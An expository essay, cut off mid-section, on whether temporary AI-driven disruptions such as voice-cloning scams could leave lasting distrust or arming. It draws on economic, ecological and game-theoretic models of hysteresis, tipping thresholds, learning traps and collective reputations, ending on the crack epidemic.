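# Lasting social harms after a temporary AI disruption

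## What it means for a social harm to outlast its cause

Some social disruptions end when their cause ends, while others leave damage behind. Trains run again after a rail strike, but a civil war can leave a country full of rifles for decades after the ceasefire. Economists, ecologists and sociologists have each developed terms for such lasting damage. The question now arises whether a temporary wave of fraud, fake recordings or job loss driven by artificial intelligence (AI) could also leave communities distrustful, or armed, even after people have brought the technology under control.

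Suppose that for a year, criminals target a town with voice-cloning software, which imitates a particular person's speech from a short recording. They ring residents in the voice of a daughter or a neighbour and ask for money. The police eventually arrest the gang, and the phone companies learn to block the method. Two years later, residents still let the phone ring when a neighbour calls, and someone who has fallen at home may have to try four houses before anybody answers. The reason residents are still reluctant to answer determines whether the problem will fade with time or persist however long the town waits.

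### Hysteresis, strict and loose

*Hysteresis* means that a system's present state depends on its past, so removing a cause does not undo its effect. *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem* (Blanchard and Summers, 1986) applied the idea to Western Europe, where unemployment had climbed since the early 1970s and showed no sign of falling. In the United Kingdom, it averaged 1.9 per cent in the 1960s and had reached 12 per cent by 1985. Shocks such as higher oil prices, slower productivity growth and tight budgets could help explain the rise, but standard theory offered no good explanation for why their effects lasted so long.

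Blanchard and Summers separate a strict sense of the word from a loose one, and a little arithmetic shows the difference. Let u be the gap between unemployment and its usual level, let e be whatever new shock arrives this year, and suppose that

u(this year) = ρ × u(last year) + e

If ρ is exactly 1, a shock never fades, which is hysteresis in the strict sense. If ρ is a little below 1, the shock fades slowly, and economists often call that hysteresis too. Using roughly a century of annual figures, Blanchard and Summers estimated ρ at 0.93 for the United Kingdom and 0.90 for the United States. At those values, half of a shock disappears in about nine and a half years in the United Kingdom and six and a half in the United States. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, so even a century of data leaves some doubt about whether British shocks fade slowly or never fade. A study of trust with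 only a handful of survey years would leave much more doubt.

The economists Allen and Donaldson (2022), in *Persistence and path dependence*, give the two cases separate names. *Persistence* is the long decay of a temporary change. *Path dependence* is a permanent effect of a temporary change, which occurs because the system settles into a different steady state. In their model of how people spread themselves across towns, a single town considered alone can settle down after a shock while the country as a whole moves toward a new pattern. Observers therefore need to know the level at which conditions are settling, as well as that they are settling.

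### Four kinds of persistence

The simplest reason for the silence in the town is *slow decay*. Residents' fear wears off, and each month a few more of them pick up the phone and find that nothing bad happens. The harm lasts only as long as people take to forget or learn. *What Future for History Dependence in Spatial Economics?* (Lin and Rauch, 2020) reviews a well-known test for this kind of recovery, which Davis and Weinstein ran on Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War. If lasting natural advantages alone determine a city's relative size, a city that suffers a huge but temporary blow should return to its old growth path. Hiroshima and Nagasaki both returned to theirs quickly.

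A *durable stock* is something that a shock leaves behind and that wears out slowly. Residents may have bought handsets that reject unknown numbers, or taken their own numbers out of the directory. Guns are a more serious example, since a gun bought in a frightening year still works long afterwards. Blanchard and Summers considered a similar explanation for unemployment, in which a slump reduces the number of factories and machines and so leaves too few jobs. They were sceptical because investment had collapsed in the 1930s, yet employment recovered fast in several countries once they rearmed. Similar reasoning applies to social harms. If behaviour can change quickly while the stock stays the same, the stock was probably not what was sustaining the behaviour.

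*Scarring* is lasting damage to the people who lived through a shock, regardless of what others around them do. A widow who lost her savings to a scam that used a cloned voice may never trust phone calls again, even if her neighbours do. In labour markets, unemployed people lose skills, or retire early and don't return. The clearest evidence in Blanchard and Summers's discussion comes from a benign case. In 1950, American women old enough to have worked during the Second World War were in the labour force at higher rates than pre-war trends predicted, while women too young to have done war work were in it at lower rates than predicted. The effect lasted among those who had the experience and did not pass to the women who came just after.

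In a *self-reinforcing equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour persists because each person's best response to the others is to keep it up. Honest callers in the town have noticed that nobody answers, so they have stopped ringing. Most of the remaining calls are junk, so refusing them is now sensible even for someone who has never heard of the scams, and every refusal gives honest callers another reason not to ring. The underlying condition is what economists call *strategic complementarity*, in which an act becomes more worthwhile to each person as more people do it. The same structure can arise with *defensive arming*, in which people acquire weapons for protection against others who are or may be armed.

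Blanchard and Summers preferred to explain European unemployment by a mechanism of roughly this type. They assume that workers who have jobs, the "insiders", bargain over wages and care only about keeping those jobs. A slump reduces the number of insiders, and those who remain set a wage that suits their smaller group, so the people who lost their jobs stay unemployed. No one intends this unemployment, and it can continue long after the slump ends.

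Distrust can also last through a *learning trap*, in which people who avoid each other never get the evidence that would correct them. A resident who never answers the phone won't find out that the calls have become safe. A learning trap resembles the equilibrium just described and often accompanies it, but the resident's caution is mistaken in the trap and justified in the equilibrium, where nearly all calls really are junk.

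### Telling them apart

All four kinds would produce the same main finding after two years, that people still aren't answering. They differ in what happens later and in what happens to people who did not experience the shock.

| Kind | Calls answered in later years | A family that moves in after the scams | What would end the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decay | Climb back to the old level, after a small shock or a large one | Answers as people did before | Time |
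| Durable stock | Climb as the equipment wears out | Answers, unless it buys the equipment too | Removing the equipment |
| Scarring | Stay low among victims; the town's average rises as victims leave or die | Answers as people did before | Help for the victims |
| Self-reinforcing equilibrium | Stay low with no end in sight | Soon learns not to answer | Getting enough people to answer at the same time |

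The newcomers are the most useful column. A family with no memory of the scams cannot be scarred by them, so if it stops answering within a few months, something in the town's present behaviour must be teaching it to. (It might also have heard stories from next door, which is why one would want to see whether its members start answering again after they move away.)

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Lin and Rauch describe how Germany's main air hub moved from Berlin to Frankfurt after the country was divided, and stayed there after reunification. This could be an equilibrium in which airlines go where other airlines are, but the hub is also a durable stock, because the cost of building it is sunk. Bleakley and Lin's study of American towns that grew up at portages, where boatmen had to unload and carry goods overland, gives a clearer example. The portages lost their purpose long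 ago, yet the towns have kept their size relative to others. They don't have unusually many roads, railways or old houses, so the most likely explanation is that people and firms stay because others are there. Even with good research designs, Lin and Rauch find it somewhat difficult to separate the effects of durable assets from those of mutual dependence.

Their review also finds that, with a few important exceptions, wars and epidemics have not permanently changed the fortunes of whole cities or large regions. The evidence for lasting effects is stronger for particular industries within cities, and strongest for neighbourhoods. Findings about house prices may not hold for trust, but they suggest that a national average could recover while some neighbourhoods do not.

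Ecologists have argued over the same problem for longer, because a lake or a shoreline can also shift to a new condition and stay there. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) concluded that field observations can provide hints, but not proof, of such alternative stable states. Menge, Bracken and colleagues (2017), in *Alternative state?*, list five requirements for identifying one. The two states must occur in the same place and under the same environment. The new state must persist for several generations and resist repeated disturbance, and it must have begun with a brief intervention rather than continuing pressure. Their experiment began in 1974, when they stripped the dominant seaweed from stretches of rocky shore. A canopy of a different seaweed was still there 38 years later.

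Few social harms could meet that standard. Several human generations span most of a century, and convincing voice clones have existed for only a few years, so for AI we have to use the newcomer comparison instead of the generational one. The requirement that the environment be unchanged is at least as hard to apply. If the scammers still call now and then, the town's environment is different from before, and its caution may just be a reasonable response to that.

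Research on such questions often uses *generalized trust*, the share of people who tell a survey that most people can be trusted. It is cheap to collect, and many countries have decades of data. But it measures opinions about people in general, and a resident of the town could still believe that most people are honest but stop answering the phone because most calls are fraudulent.

*Difference-in-differences* is a method that compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one. Suppose the share of residents who answer a neighbour's call falls from 80 to 50 per cent in the scam town, and from 80 to 70 per cent in a similar town that the gang never rang. The share fell by 30 points in the scam town and 10 in the other, so the estimated effect of the scams is a 20-point fall. This assumes that without the scams both towns would have changed by the same amount. If news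 of the scams also frightened people in the other town, the estimate is too low. Repeating the calculation each year shows whether the gap is closing, but explaining why requires evidence about newcomers, equipment and victims.

### When a technology counts as controlled

"After AI is under control" can mean three rather different things, and the difference affects what would count as a lasting harm.

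One way the cause can end is that the technology is withdrawn, so the software is gone and nobody can clone a voice any more. This case gives the cleanest test, since any caution that remains must come from the past or from other people's behaviour. But withdrawal is hard to picture for software that people have already copied.

A disruption may also subside because use of the technology is restricted. Voice-cloning software still exists, but only licensed studios may run it, and the police pursue everyone else. Some abuse continues. Suppose scams fall from one call in twenty to one in two thousand. Whether a resident should still hesitate to answer depends on how much harm a successful scam or a missed call would do, and somebody with large savings and few friends may well have good reason to hesitate. A researcher who dated the end of the shock to the passage of the licensing law would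 mistakenly call this hysteresis, because part of the cause remains.

In the remaining sense, *defences neutralise* the technology. Criminals keep trying, but the network filters out their attempts or the banks hold the transfers. The phone companies did more or less this in the imagined town. The rate of attack stays high while the rate of harm drops, and residents may be unable to see the drop. Defences also have drawbacks. If the town's defence is that everyone hangs up and rings back on a known number, the harm has shrunk to a small permanent nuisance, and its cause, strictly speaking, is still present.

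Whether a harm has persisted depends on the rate at which people are being harmed and what they believe that rate to be. Whether AI can actually be controlled in any of these senses is a separate question.

### The argument as a set of premises

The worry about lasting harm can be set out in five steps.

1. A large shock changes how people behave.
2. The shock ends.
3. By that time the new behaviour has passed a tipping threshold.
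4. The behaviour then sustains itself without the shock.
5. Nothing pushes it back.

If all five hold, the harm continues indefinitely. A *tipping threshold* is the level above which a behaviour spreads by itself and below which it dies out. Suppose that in a town free of scammers, ignoring the phone is the sensible choice only when more than half the town ignores it. If the bad year raised the share of people ignoring the phone to 40 per cent, the habit will shrink once the gang is in prison, but at 60 per cent it will spread.

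The third step is easy to get wrong because the threshold is lower during the shock than after it. While the scammers are active, ignoring the phone is worthwhile even when few others do it. A habit's accelerating spread during the crisis is therefore weak evidence that it will last. To last, it must be common enough to pass the higher threshold that applies once the cause has gone.

Thresholds can also make a social harm harder to reverse than it was to cause. In *Polarization and tipping points* (2021), Macy, Ma and colleagues simulated a 100-member legislature and found that polarization was extremely difficult to reverse once it had passed a critical level. Even a threat shared by both parties could fail to reunite them. The simulation uses no data from real legislatures, and the researchers offer it as a source of hypotheses.

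A harm can sustain itself without a threshold. In the extreme version of the insider story, any level of employment sustains itself, so even a small shock has a permanent effect, and larger shocks have larger effects. The five steps describe a more dramatic possibility, in which a community either recovers or settles into a different state.

Climate researchers have made an argument of the same form. Some climate policy now assumes that the world will overshoot its temperature limit for a while, and that removing carbon dioxide from the air will bring the temperature back down by the end of the century. In *Negative social tipping dynamics resulting from and reinforcing Earth system destabilization*, Spaiser, Juhola and colleagues (2024) argue that the overshoot may trigger changes, in societies as well as in ice sheets and forests, that a return to lower temperatures would not reverse. One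 such change is *anomie*, a breakdown of social norms, trust and ties. They acknowledge that nobody has yet studied tipping in anomie directly, and they rely on indirect evidence, such as findings that distress, deviant behaviour and distrust can each spread from person to person. They also note that disasters can bring communities together, with disillusion following later if long-term help doesn't arrive. The evidence of spread from person to person is a reason to take the third step seriously, but it has no bearing on the fourth, since influenza outbreaks also spread that way and then end.

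### Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and Jedlička's objection

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes the closest argument to this one in writing on AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh's *accumulative hypothesis* is that the catastrophe could come through a long series of smaller disruptions, each survivable, which weaken society's capacity to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Most writers in the field have instead pictured a single decisive event, typically the arrival of a superintelligent system with the wrong goals.

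She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake material has polluted public debate, and synthetic messages imitate trusted contacts so convincingly that people can no longer rely on personal ties to judge what is genuine. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and the distrust built up over the preceding years makes it harder to restore order.

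The cloned voices of the imagined town would fit easily into Kasirzadeh's scenario, but the two stories differ in how the disruption unfolds and how it ends. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, nobody brings the technology under control, and disruptions keep arriving and make each other worse until there is an irreversible collapse. The town suffers one shock, which stops, and it still functions afterward, only less well. Separate shocks have little cumulative effect if communities recover fully between them, but if each leaves some distrust behind, a society could grow more fragile even while dealing successfully with every disruption in turn. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends on either disruptions overlapping or harms persisting, so evidence about persistence is directly relevant to it.

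Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this type contain only feedback that reinforces the risk and none that slows it down. The people in them watch their society slide towards catastrophe and put up no meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have behaved in the past. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and, more recently, Hollywood's writers struck for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise, and change the course of the technology, so that several futures are possible where the gradual scenarios show only one.

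The objection is partly fair, and "only" is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries along the way, and she leaves open the question of how to identify the point where stabilising feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. But in the scenario itself, the stabilising forces never succeed. Where resistance does appear in her paper, in a passage on surveillance, it makes matters worse. When citizens resist closer monitoring, governments respond with more surveillance.

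Jedlička's point is an objection to the last of the five steps, the assumption that nothing counteracts the harm. In the town, many things might counteract it. Families could agree on a password. A parish or a football club could get two hundred people to start answering their phones on the same weekend. The phone company also has a reason to restore confidence, since it earns nothing from calls that nobody makes.

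Most of Jedlička's examples, however, are of resistance, which is different from correction. He says himself that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. A movement against AI companies might succeed completely and still leave the neighbours no more willing to answer each other's calls. Some kinds of mobilisation could even be the lasting harm, if people who have stopped trusting the authorities to protect them decide to arm themselves. Jedlička also accepts that temporary events can have permanent results. He includes lock-in among his mechanisms and gives the example of American railways, where the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one track gauge displace more than twenty others.

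Jedlička grants that societies have often corrected themselves in time, but warns against taking too much comfort from this, because the record comes from those that escaped (survivorship bias). This is a serious difficulty for studying human extinction, since there are no failed cases to examine. It is a smaller one for harms to a town or a country, because communities that never regained their trust or never gave up their guns still exist, and researchers can compare them with communities that did.

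## How distrust and arming can sustain themselves

A town can tip into lasting distrust if each resident responds strongly enough to what the others do. A small model with invented numbers shows how strong that response must be and how long a threat must last before removing the threat no longer helps.

### A threshold model

Let d be the share of residents who take some costly defence, such as carrying a gun for protection, and let s be the threat from outside, such as a gang. Each resident adds the outside threat to the share of people who carried a gun last period, and carries one herself if the total reaches her personal limit. So

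d(next period) = F(d + s)

where F(x) is the share of residents whose limit is x or less. Other people's guns belong in the sum because they make any quarrel more dangerous, and because a man who expects his opponent to shoot may shoot first, as happened around American crack markets. The idea comes from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), in which each person joins in once a certain number or proportion of others have done so. Granovetter calls this personal limit a threshold. It is different from the tipping threshold, which belongs to the town as a whole.

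Suppose 10 per cent of the residents always carry a gun, 20 per cent never will, and the limits of the remaining 70 per cent are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.6. F then equals 0.1 for values below 0.3, rises in a straight line to 0.8 at 0.6, and stays at 0.8 after that.

With no outside threat, the share of people who carry stays constant only if F(d) = d. This holds at 0.1, where the total is so low that only the people who always carry do so, and at 0.8, where the total exceeds every limit. On the sloping part, F(d) = 0.1 + (7/3)(d − 0.3), which equals d at 0.45. But small changes from 0.45 grow. If the share slips to 0.44, it will be 0.43 next period and keep falling, and if it rises to 0.46, it will be 0.47 next period and keep rising. The tipping threshold is therefore 0.45, between the stable states at 0.1 and 0.8.

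The table shows four histories of the town. In two, the town starts peaceful and then faces a threat of 0.3. In the other two, it starts heavily armed and then faces a push of 0.25 in the opposite direction.

| Period | Threat of 0.3 for one period | Threat of 0.3 for two periods | Push of −0.25 for one period | Push of −0.25 for two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
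| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A gang that leaves after one period does no permanent damage. A third of the town is armed by then, which is below 0.45, so carrying guns dies out. If the gang stays for a second period, its threat adds to the threat from the guns that residents bought in the first. The combined threat is 0.63, above everybody's limit, and the armed share of the town jumps to 0.8. The gang's departure then makes no difference, because residents now carry guns because of each other.

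A threat below 0.2 could last forever without arming anyone new, since the total would never reach 0.3. A threat above 0.35 tips the town in a single period. Between those values, the outcome depends on how long the threat lasts.

It also matters whether the threat goes away completely. Suppose that after one bad period the threat falls from 0.3 to 0.1 instead of to zero. A threat of 0.1 would have been harmless in the peaceful town. But a third of the residents are now armed, and the remaining threat lowers the tipping threshold from 0.45 to 0.275, so the armed share rises from 0.33 to 0.41, then 0.59, then 0.8. Partial control of a technology that leaves some abuse could therefore fail to prevent a lasting harm that complete control at the same moment would have prevented.

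Arresting the gang only returns s to zero. Bringing the share back down from 0.8 requires a negative s, meaning something that makes carrying a gun less worthwhile than it was before the trouble started, such as a buy-back, stiffer penalties, or a pact to disarm together. One period of it brings the share down to 0.68, and then the share climbs back. Two periods bring it to 0.41, after which it falls by itself. A push weaker than 0.2 would fail however long it lasted. In this model, disarming the town takes no more force than arming it, because the numbers are symmetrical around 0.45. But somebody has to organise and pay for the downward push, whereas the gang supplied the upward one at no cost to the town.

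None of this would happen if residents' limits were more varied. If a tenth still always carry and a fifth never do, but the other limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(x) becomes 0.1 + 0.7x and the only resting point is one third. A one-period threat of 0.3 raises the share to 0.54, and in each later period 30 per cent of the remaining excess over one third disappears. Strategic complementarity is still present, but ten more armed residents lead only seven others to arm, who lead about five more, and the effect dies out. A second stable state requires F to be steep enough somewhere that ten more armed residents lead more than ten others to arm. Evidence that people copy their neighbours' caution therefore does not establish a tipping threshold, though research on Russia after the 2009 recession has found signs of one in trust.

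Small differences between communities can also lead to very different outcomes. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which the first will riot alone, the second will riot if one other person does, the third if two do, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needs one companion needs two instead, the first rioter remains alone, even though the average number of companions needed is almost the same. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling was working on such models at about the same time and found that they can have several resting points. Granovetter's contribution was to ask which of these a group would reach if it started with nobody acting.

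The riot example probably exaggerates how much one person's temperament can determine what happens to a town. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to such details, and so easier to predict.

### Why a linear model cannot tip

The need for a steep response is a problem for a recent model of how AI could destroy public trust. In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) consider governments that use AI to decide matters such as welfare or health care. In their model, controversies over unfair decisions reduce trust, and reduced trust produces more controversies. They conclude that even minor biases in an algorithm can lead to an irreversible collapse of trust unless institutions intervene strongly.

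Their model joins two existing ones. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion, people move towards the views of those around them but never entirely give up the view they started with. A Hawkes process describes events that make further events more likely for a while, as one scandal sets journalists looking for the next. For a single person, with trust T, controversy S and a fading memory H of the past, the combined model is

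T(next) = awT + (1 − a)T(original) + bS

S = μ + H

H(next) = γH + αT + βS

Here a is the person's openness to influence, w is the weight of that influence, and b is her reaction to controversy. The background level of controversy is μ, and memory fades more slowly when γ is higher. The extent to which controversy produces more controversy is β, and the effect of trust on later controversy is α.

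Lai and colleagues collect these coefficients for a whole population in a matrix J, which determines how a disturbance changes from one step to the next. Disturbances die out if and only if ρ(J) < 1, where ρ(J) is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. This is roughly the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks at each step. When trust and controversy affect each other only weakly, the condition is close to β + γ < 1. In their simulations, the system became unstable when β reached about 0.50 with γ at 0.5, and when γ reached about 0.70 with β at 0.3. When the population was divided into echo chambers, it became unstable at slightly lower values.

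This is a stability condition, but it doesn't separate a trusting state from a distrustful one. Every equation in the model is linear apart from added constants. If a stable system of this kind had two resting points, the gap between them would have to shrink as any disturbance does, but it can't, because resting points don't move. A stable version of the model therefore has exactly one resting point, and trust returns to it after a temporary shock of any size.

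If ρ(J) is above 1, the model has no low-trust state to settle into either. Disturbances grow, and trust soon leaves the range between 0 and 2 in which Lai and colleagues define it. A scandal cannot move the system from the stable case to the unstable one, because β and γ are fixed. If public outrage could raise β for a time, trust would diverge, but it would return to its old resting point once β fell again. A temporary cause therefore never leaves a permanent low-trust state in this model, however it is set up.

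The signs of α and b are also a problem. In the simulations α is positive, so higher trust leads to more controversy. In the run that varies β, Lai and colleagues also make b positive, so controversy raises trust. A runaway in that run would therefore raise trust rather than collapse it. Making both coefficients negative would produce the loop they describe without changing the stability condition, which depends on α and b only through their product.

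Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their model is mainly linear, that real trust may have tipping points and irreversible collapses, and that they have not fitted the model to data. They suggest adding S-shaped responses in future work, which could give the model a steep section like the one in the town's F. For now, the model is better suited to slow decay. With the values they use most often, β + γ is 0.9, and a disturbance in controversy halves in between six and seven steps. If β + γ were 0.99, halving would take 69 steps, and researchers running a short study could mistake the disturbance for permanent damage.

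### War as a signal

The threshold model takes everyone's limits as given, so it can't explain why people would keep fearing neighbours who mean them no harm. Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti (2013), in *War Signals*, derive this fear from what one group can learn about another, in order to explain why civil wars keep breaking out in the same countries.

In the model, two ethnic groups, A and B, share a country. In each period, A decides whether to attack B. If it doesn't, each member of A meets a randomly chosen member of B, and the two have a chance to do business that requires trust. For example, a producer might hand goods to a middleman who pays after selling them. Both do well if both cooperate. Someone who cooperates with a cheat ends up worse off than if she hadn't cooperated, so people cooperate more when they expect the other side to cooperate.

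Group B doesn't know whether group A is trustworthy, meaning that many of A's members are inclined to deal fairly with outsiders. B also doesn't know what A would gain from a war this year. Occasionally the gain is so large that any group would attack, or war would be so damaging to the attacker that no group would. Otherwise, A weighs the gain from war against the trade it would lose.

While B's trust is reasonably high, a trustworthy A has a lot of trade to lose and keeps the peace in ordinary times, but an untrustworthy A attacks. War is therefore a sign, though an unreliable one, that A is untrustworthy, so B trusts A less after each war and more after each peaceful period. When trust falls, B's members trade more cautiously with A. Members of A expect this and become cautious too, so trade shrinks and A has less to lose by fighting. Below a certain level of trust, even a trustworthy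 A will attack in ordinary times.

At that point, both kinds of group act in the same way, so B learns nothing from what A does. If a peaceful period comes, B correctly assumes that war would have brought too great a loss that year, so peace cannot restore trust, however long it lasts.

This can take very little bad luck. Suppose overwhelming reasons for war arise in one period out of five, and overwhelming reasons against it in another one out of five. Each war then divides B's odds that A is trustworthy by four, and each peaceful period multiplies them by four. If B begins with odds of 10 to 1 in A's favour, and learning stops when the odds fall below even, one war reduces them to 2.5 to 1 and a second to 0.6 to 1, which is inside the trap. From then on, war breaks out in four periods out of five instead of one, even though A hasn't changed. By the formula Rohner and colleagues derive for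 this case, a trustworthy A has a 1 in 16 chance of ever falling into the trap at the start, and a 1 in 4 chance after a single war. An accidental war, perhaps started by a belligerent minority, does the same damage as a deliberate one because B can't tell the difference.

The persistence here has a different cause than in the armed town. Rohner and colleagues choose conditions under which trade would have only one possible outcome if everyone knew A's character. The trap is a learning trap in that it exists because learning is imperfect, and reliable news about A would end it. B's caution is partly justified, because A does attack most of the time, but B's mistaken view of A's character helps to cause those attacks.

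Peace imposed from outside has no lasting effect in the model. If B knows that foreign troops are preventing an attack, it learns nothing from the quiet about what A would do without them, so its beliefs are unchanged when the troops leave. Forcing the groups to live apart may even do harm, because it removes the trade that might slowly restore confidence. Rohner and colleagues recommend measures that make trade between the groups more profitable, as well as credible publicity for successful businesses that involve members of both. The point about troops would also apply to a neighbourhood that had armed itself during a wave of AI-driven crime, where residents would learn nothing from a quiet month under curfew about how their neighbours would behave once it ended.

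The trap is weaker when people can learn from trade. In the basic model, B's members know only the history of wars. Rohner and colleagues also consider a version in which some traders discover A's true character and tell their children, some of whom forget it. If one uninformed trader in five finds out in each peaceful generation, and one family in ten forgets, the informed share of B can approach but never exceed 64 per cent. The trap disappears if this ceiling is high enough. In their plotted example, the trap shrinks when 40 per cent are informed and disappears when 80 per cent are. If families never forgot, it would always disappear eventually.

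Another change to the model removes the permanent trap. If untrustworthy groups have overwhelming reasons for war more often than trustworthy ones do, B always learns a little from each war or period of peace. Wars remain frequent and distrust remains deep for a long time, but a lucky run of peace could eventually bring the country out of this state. The result that no amount of peace can help therefore depends on the simplest version of the model.

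The data fit the general picture but are a weaker test of the mechanism. Across 174 countries between 1949 and 2008, a country that had a civil war in one five-year period was 36 percentage points more likely than others to have one in the next. After allowing for income, democracy, oil, terrain and ethnic make-up, the difference was still 30 points. Lower trust was also associated with more war later, but that comparison rests on 101 observations, and Rohner and colleagues don't claim that it is causal. They also cite a survey taken after Kenya's 2007 election violence, in which people trusted other ethnic groups less and their own group more, and reported doing less business with other groups.

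All of this is compatible with a war trap, but also with a lasting stock of weapons. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, whose work Rohner and colleagues discuss, argue that wars recur partly because each one leaves cheap military equipment behind.

### When hostility stops being evidence

However, many long conflicts end, some without either side winning. Northern Ireland's paramilitaries declared ceasefires in 1994, and France and Germany became close partners after generations of enmity. In *Cycles of Conflict*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) argue that a spiral of distrust can bring about its own end.

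In their model, members of two groups take turns. Each player sees how the previous player, from the other group, appeared to treat her, and then decides how to treat the next one. A normal player wants to answer friendliness with friendliness and hostility with hostility. There is a small chance that the other group is always hostile, and a small chance that a friendly act will look hostile. A single misreading is enough to start a spiral in which each normal player responds to the last hostile act with another. No player knows how the spiral started.

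Suppose the chance that the other group is truly hostile is h, and the chance of misreading a friendly act is m. A player who meets hostility at turn t knows that any of the t acts so far could have been the one that somebody misread. She should therefore put the probability that the other group is truly hostile at

h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − (1 − m)^t))

As t grows, the probability that the other group really is hostile falls back towards h. With h at 10 per cent and m at 5 per cent, a hostile act at the first turn raises that probability to 69 per cent. The same act at the fifth turn raises it to only 33 per cent, because there have been more chances for an accident. A player who will risk a friendly act once the probability is below 25 per cent does so at the eighth turn. Cooperation resumes unless the other group is hostile or misreads this act as well. The count of turns then starts again,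 so the groups alternate between peace and conflict indefinitely.

In this model, a spiral takes longer to end when misreadings are rare, because an apparently hostile act is then strong evidence of hostility. With the same payoffs but only a 1 per cent chance of misreading, nobody would try a friendly act until turn 34. But more frequent misreadings also start more spirals, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that they could either raise or lower the average length of conflict. A flood of forged provocations would therefore not necessarily prolong a feud, since it would give people more to quarrel about but also more reason to suspect that the quarrel began with a forgery.

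The cycles can occur without regular timing. If players don't know how many turns have passed, they try cooperation at random intervals. If they see any fixed number of past acts, or remember a fixed number of old grievances forever, they still try cooperation again from time to time. In an earlier version, *Cycles of Distrust* (2012), Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that similar cycles can arise in political polarization, trade between groups and communication.

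In both theories, hostile acts eventually stop being informative, but the results are opposite because the theories differ in what each generation inherits. In *War Signals*, children inherit their parents' conclusion about the other group and cannot revise it once new evidence stops arriving. In *Cycles of Conflict*, they inherit only a recent impression and an idea of how many chances there have been for a mistake. When the impression stops being informative, they fall back on their initial opinion of the other group, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume to be favourable enough for cooperation. If that initial opinion were bad, forgetting would not restore cooperation.

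Limited memory allows the conflict to begin and also ends it. A group that knew the conflict began when the other side misread its act would see that the other side was only responding, and would make peace at once. Good records would help settle such a conflict if both sides believed them. Records that list only the other side's offences could prolong it by preserving a conclusion that the next generation might otherwise have dropped.

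### Inheriting a bad name

Distrust can outlast the people who caused it, even when no one remembers a grievance. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, shows how the newest members of a group can suffer for what their predecessors did. He analyzes the case of corruption in a 1993 working paper with the same title.

Employers there can offer a worker either a valuable task, which suits only an honest person, or a routine one, in which a cheat can do less harm. Some workers are always honest and some always cheat. The rest are opportunists, who stay honest only if a good reputation is worth more to them than the gains from cheating. Employers sometimes find out that a worker has cheated before, but they often miss it, and they can't see how long anyone has been working.

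Widespread honesty and widespread cheating can each sustain themselves. If most people are honest, employers trust anyone with a clean record, so opportunists have a reason to keep theirs clean. If most people cheat, a clean record usually means only that nobody has caught the worker yet. Employers then give everyone only routine work, so opportunists gain nothing by being honest.

Tirole begins with the honest situation and supposes that for one period the gains from cheating are so large that all the opportunists cheat. The gains then return to normal, but the people who cheated have damaged their records and now do better to keep cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but employers suspect them because they can't distinguish them from old cheats who have escaped notice. If this suspicion takes too long to fade, the newcomers also do better to cheat, and they start cheating. The number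 of people who have cheated therefore never falls, and the next newcomers face the same suspicion.

Suppose that 30 per cent of workers are always honest, 10 per cent always cheat and 60 per cent are opportunists. Employers discover a past cheat half the time, a tenth of the workforce leaves each period, and an employer needs to be 80 per cent sure of a worker before offering the valuable task. Before the shock, an employer who sees a clean record is 94 per cent sure of the worker. One period after it, she could be only 53 per cent sure, even if every newcomer were behaving honestly. Newcomers would have to behave honestly for ten periods before her confidence rose back above 80 per cent. A newcomer who expects to wait that long, and who may well have left by then, has little reason to stay honest, so those ten periods of honest behaviour never happen.

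This could explain why, in the imagined scam town, a family with no memory of the scams soon learns not to answer the phone. In Tirole's account, the bad name would fade under either of two conditions. If people leave and arrive quickly, the tainted generation is soon gone, and newcomers may find it worthwhile to wait for the bad name to fade. If employers could see when each worker had arrived, they would have no reason to blame new workers for the old scandal. Tirole notes that the effect is permanent only because employers can't see this.

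A short crackdown can fail for a similar reason. Tough enforcement makes cheating unprofitable for one period, so the opportunists behave honestly. But suspicion takes several clean periods to fade, and if it will last long enough after the crackdown, cheating becomes the better choice again as soon as enforcement relaxes. In this model, one period of honesty may therefore not undo the permanent rise in corruption that one bad period can cause. Tirole presents this as a suggestive example because he has no general proof that corruption rises more easily than it falls.

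## Crack markets and gun carrying in American cities

The crack epidemic is one of the best-documented shocks that seem to have left people armed after the worst had passed. Violent street markets for the drug spread across American cities in the 1980s and early 1990s, and most of that violence receded within about a decade. Many years later, young Black men in those cities were still dying in shootings far more often than older Black men.

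### How the guns spread

By the early 1980s Colombian traffickers had brought so much powder cocaine into Miami, New York and Los Angeles that its price was falling, though most poor people still couldn't afford it. Local dealers learned to cook the powder with baking soda and water into small, smokable rocks, and sold single doses for as little as two or three dollars. The high was intense but short, so a customer might come back several times a day.

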